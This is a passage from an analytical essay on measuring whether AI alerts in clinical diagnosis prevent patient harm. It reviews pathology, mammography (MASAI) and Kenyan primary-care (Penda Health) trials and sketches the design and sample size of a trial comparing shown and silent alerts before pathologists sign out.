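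Pathologists using AI found 8 of 10 micrometastases (deposits smaller than 2 millimetres) before the special stain, compared with 7 of 14 without AI. The numbers are too small to rule out chance. The main result was a 32 percent lower risk of needing the stain to find a metastasis, but it appeared only after the researchers adjusted for the size of the metastases. Without the adjustment, the reduction was 9 percent and could easily have been chance. In 27 timed readings, pathologists averaged 3 minutes 41 seconds with AI and 6 minutes 4 seconds without it.

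Because the stain followed every negative reading, it could reveal most of the cancers that the pathologist had missed. This protected patients but meant that the trial could not show whether AI prevents harm. The trial mainly measured how much staining and time the software could save.

In the trial, one pathologist overlooked a micrometastasis that the software had outlined in yellow and orange, its colours for low and intermediate suspicion. Pathologists reviewed an average of about ten false marks per slide, and a typical specimen had nine slides. The false marks were usually easy to recognise as blood vessels, nerves or other normal tissue, but after dismissing dozens of them, a pathologist can easily overlook a mark that shows cancer.

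Finding more cancer cells did not always matter for treatment. Eighteen specimens contained only isolated tumour cells, the smallest kind of deposit, and this finding could have affected treatment for just 5 patients.

### MASAI: cancers that appear between screenings

A much larger trial in radiology measured an outcome closer to harm. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

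The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, those diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Some were visible on the earlier mammogram, and others grew later. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to show that AI would not increase the rate by 20 percent or more, and it did. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, since the data are also compatible with no effect or a modest increase.

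In a trial with more than 100,000 participants, sensitivity rose from 73.8 to 80.5 percent with AI, a statistically significant improvement, with no loss of specificity. The published rates imply that screening found about 76 more cancers in the AI group, while interval cancers fell by only about 11. Some of the additional cancers might have caused harm after the trial's follow-up ended, so finding them early could still help, but others might never have caused any. Higher sensitivity is therefore not enough to show that a monitor prevents harm, even in a trial this large.

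The AI in MASAI assessed mammograms and influenced how many radiologists read each one. It did not check another program's output. A per-case monitor could similarly send doubtful cases to a second pathologist, but its benefit would depend on which cases it sent.

### Penda Health: better records without clearly better outcomes

The closest real-world equivalent to an alert before sign-out comes from primary care in Kenya. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a program called AI Consult, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It reads a clinician's notes during the visit and shows green for no concern, yellow for a moderate concern or red for a serious one. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing but can then ignore it. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a one-year internship.

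WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a case in which every step seems to have worked. A clinical officer examined an infant and heard a whooshing sound that could indicate a heart defect. She says she would have missed it "on any other day" and credits the program AI Consult with helping her. A specialist confirmed the defect and started treatment. Nobody can know what she would have done without the program, so a comparison group is necessary.

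*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without access to the alerts. Within each clinic, Penda had randomly chosen which clinicians got access. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records and found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with access. But the difference in how patients felt afterward could be chance. When called about a week later, 3.8 percent of these clinicians' patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the other patients. Only about 40 percent of patients answered the call.

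The reviewers may also have overestimated the improvement in care, because they saw only the written record and AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write longer notes. Two physicians reviewing the same record often disagreed about whether it contained a diagnostic error. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. Visits with AI Consult were longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

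At first, clinicians who could see the red alerts and those who could not left them unresolved at about the same rate, in 35 to 40 percent of visits. Penda then made the program faster, coached clinicians and told them how they compared with colleagues. The rate fell to 20 percent among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40 percent among the others. Pathologists may therefore not respond to a monitor as expected if their laboratory installs it without further help.

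Korom and colleagues ran the program in a "shadow mode" for the comparison group, recording its responses without displaying them, so they could count alerts that clinicians never saw. In that group, a young adult with chest pain and a rapid heartbeat died after several hidden red alerts had recommended closer examination. In the group with visible alerts, an infant with low oxygen died after red alerts had recommended giving oxygen, though it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. Better use of the program might have prevented both deaths.

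#### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, followed this with a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The main measure was a clinical outcome, treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or unsuitable prescription. A panel of family physicians, who did not know whether the clinician had used AI, decided which events qualified.

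Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 percent) with AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 percent) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but the data were compatible with anything from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. Neither the raw nor the adjusted result establishes a benefit. They point in opposite directions probably because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic, for example, contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other.

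The panel did find better diagnoses and treatment plans in the records of clinicians who had AI. It also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92 percent mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Yet clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20 percent of cases and partly in another 57 percent. The worked example assumes that half of the alerts on accepted errors lead to a correction. Given these figures, this assumption looks plausible but hardly cautious.

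Most patients in primary care recover whether or not the clinician makes a mistake, which makes harm hard to measure. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2 to 1 percent. Detecting modest changes in deaths and hospital admissions would have required more than 100,000 patients. A missed cancer diagnosis is more likely to harm the patient, but the harm may take years to appear.

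### What current pathology trials measure

Recent pathology experiments mostly measure diagnosis and don't follow what happens to patients afterwards. In *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026), pathologists who read the same cases with and without AI were more accurate with it and took about 17 percent less time, although some errors remained. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial with eight pathologists, which also had diagnostic accuracy as its main outcome.

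Two larger trials registered by Nanfang Hospital in China are unlikely to fill the gap. *AI Models in Clinical Pathology Diagnosis* describes a planned trial with 60 pathologists and 2,000 patients. It will measure accuracy, reading time, report quality, and pathologists' confidence and satisfaction, but not harm. The other trial, *AI-Assisted Pathologist Performance Improvement*, aims to enrol 1,000 participants and finish in November 2027. Its title suggests a similar focus on pathologists' performance. Both trials compare pathologists with and without AI, so neither tests a monitor.

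### A trial of shown and silent alerts

In a direct test, all pathologists would use the same diagnostic software, and the monitor would run on every case. Pathologists in one arm would see the alerts before sign-out, while in the other arm the system would record them silently, as Penda's did. The main outcome would be consequential error, meaning a wrong signed diagnosis that would make the patient's treatment worse.

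Suppose that the rate of consequential errors is 1.3 percent with silent alerts, borrowing the figure from Articulate Pro, and that showing the alerts halves it to 0.65 percent. With *p*₁ and *p*₂ as the two rates, the number of cases needed in each arm is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference by chance to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it is real (its power). The trial therefore needs about 3,600 cases per arm.

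A sample of 3,600 cases per arm is probably too small. If each pathologist either always sees the alerts or never does, the trial has to allow for some pathologists making more errors than others. Agweyu and colleagues multiplied their sample size by 1.5 for the same reason, which would mean 5,400 cases per arm here. The three hospitals in Articulate Pro handle about 2,600 prostate biopsies a year between them, so they would need more than four years to fill both arms.

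Halving the rate is also optimistic. Many consequential errors have nothing to do with a wrong AI output, and a monitor can't prevent those. In the worked example, the monitor helped about one patient in 1,000, which would reduce the rate only from 1.3 to 1.2 percent:

| Effect of showing alerts | Cases per arm |
|---|---|
| From 1.3% to 0.65%, randomising cases | 3,600 |
| From 1.3% to 0.65%, randomising pathologists | 5,400 |
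| From 1.3% to 1.2%, randomising cases | 194,000 |

Researchers could make the trial much smaller by randomising only cases with an alert, since the two arms treat all other cases alike. If a monitor issues 120 alerts per 1,000 cases and still catches 77 percent of wrong outputs, then on the earlier assumptions about 1.9 of those 120 cases, or 1.6 percent, would otherwise end in a consequential error. The trial could detect a halving of that rate with about 2,900 alerts per arm, which would require about 48,000 cases in total instead of 388,000. This estimate leaves out errors unrelated to the AI output, which would increase the number of cases needed.

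The drawback is that pathologists would know the system was hiding some alerts, so they could not be reassured by the absence of one. The trial would then miss any harm from pathologists relaxing when there is no alert. Randomising pathologists would capture this effect but require a much larger trial. It might be sensible to start with the smaller trial and run the larger one only if showing alerts clearly reduced errors.

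#### Finding the errors without favouring either arm

A panel of pathologists would have to establish the correct diagnosis without knowing the AI output, the trial arm or whether there was an alert. The panel should review every case with an alert, whether or not the pathologist saw it, and a random sample of the rest. If it reviewed only cases in which the pathologist had changed the diagnosis, it would search for errors more thoroughly in the arm with visible alerts. The random sample is also the only way to estimate how many errors the pathologist, the software and the monitor all missed. Treating doctors, who also would not know the trial arm, would then judge whether each error would have affected treatment.

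Researchers have to count false diagnoses of cancer as well as missed cancers, and correct diagnoses that pathologists abandon after a false alarm. They should also record extra stains, repeat biopsies, the time to the final report and the minutes spent on each alert. Otherwise a monitor could appear beneficial only because nobody had counted the harm, delay and extra work it caused.

Hiding an alert that might reveal a cancer is hard to justify unless someone reviews it soon afterwards. The death after silent alerts in Kenya shows the danger. In prostate cancer there is usually time for this review, because treatment rarely starts within days of the biopsy. The panel could review cases with silent alerts within a few days of sign-out and call the treating physician if it found an error. The trial would then measure errors that would have caused harm, while preventing most of that harm. Researchers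 could later use cancer registries to find tumours that everyone had missed.

In a third arm of the trial, pathologists could take a second look at randomly chosen cases, as many as the alerts lead them to re-examine. If those second looks prevented as many errors as the alerts did, the laboratory would do better to spend its money on pathologists' time than on a monitor.
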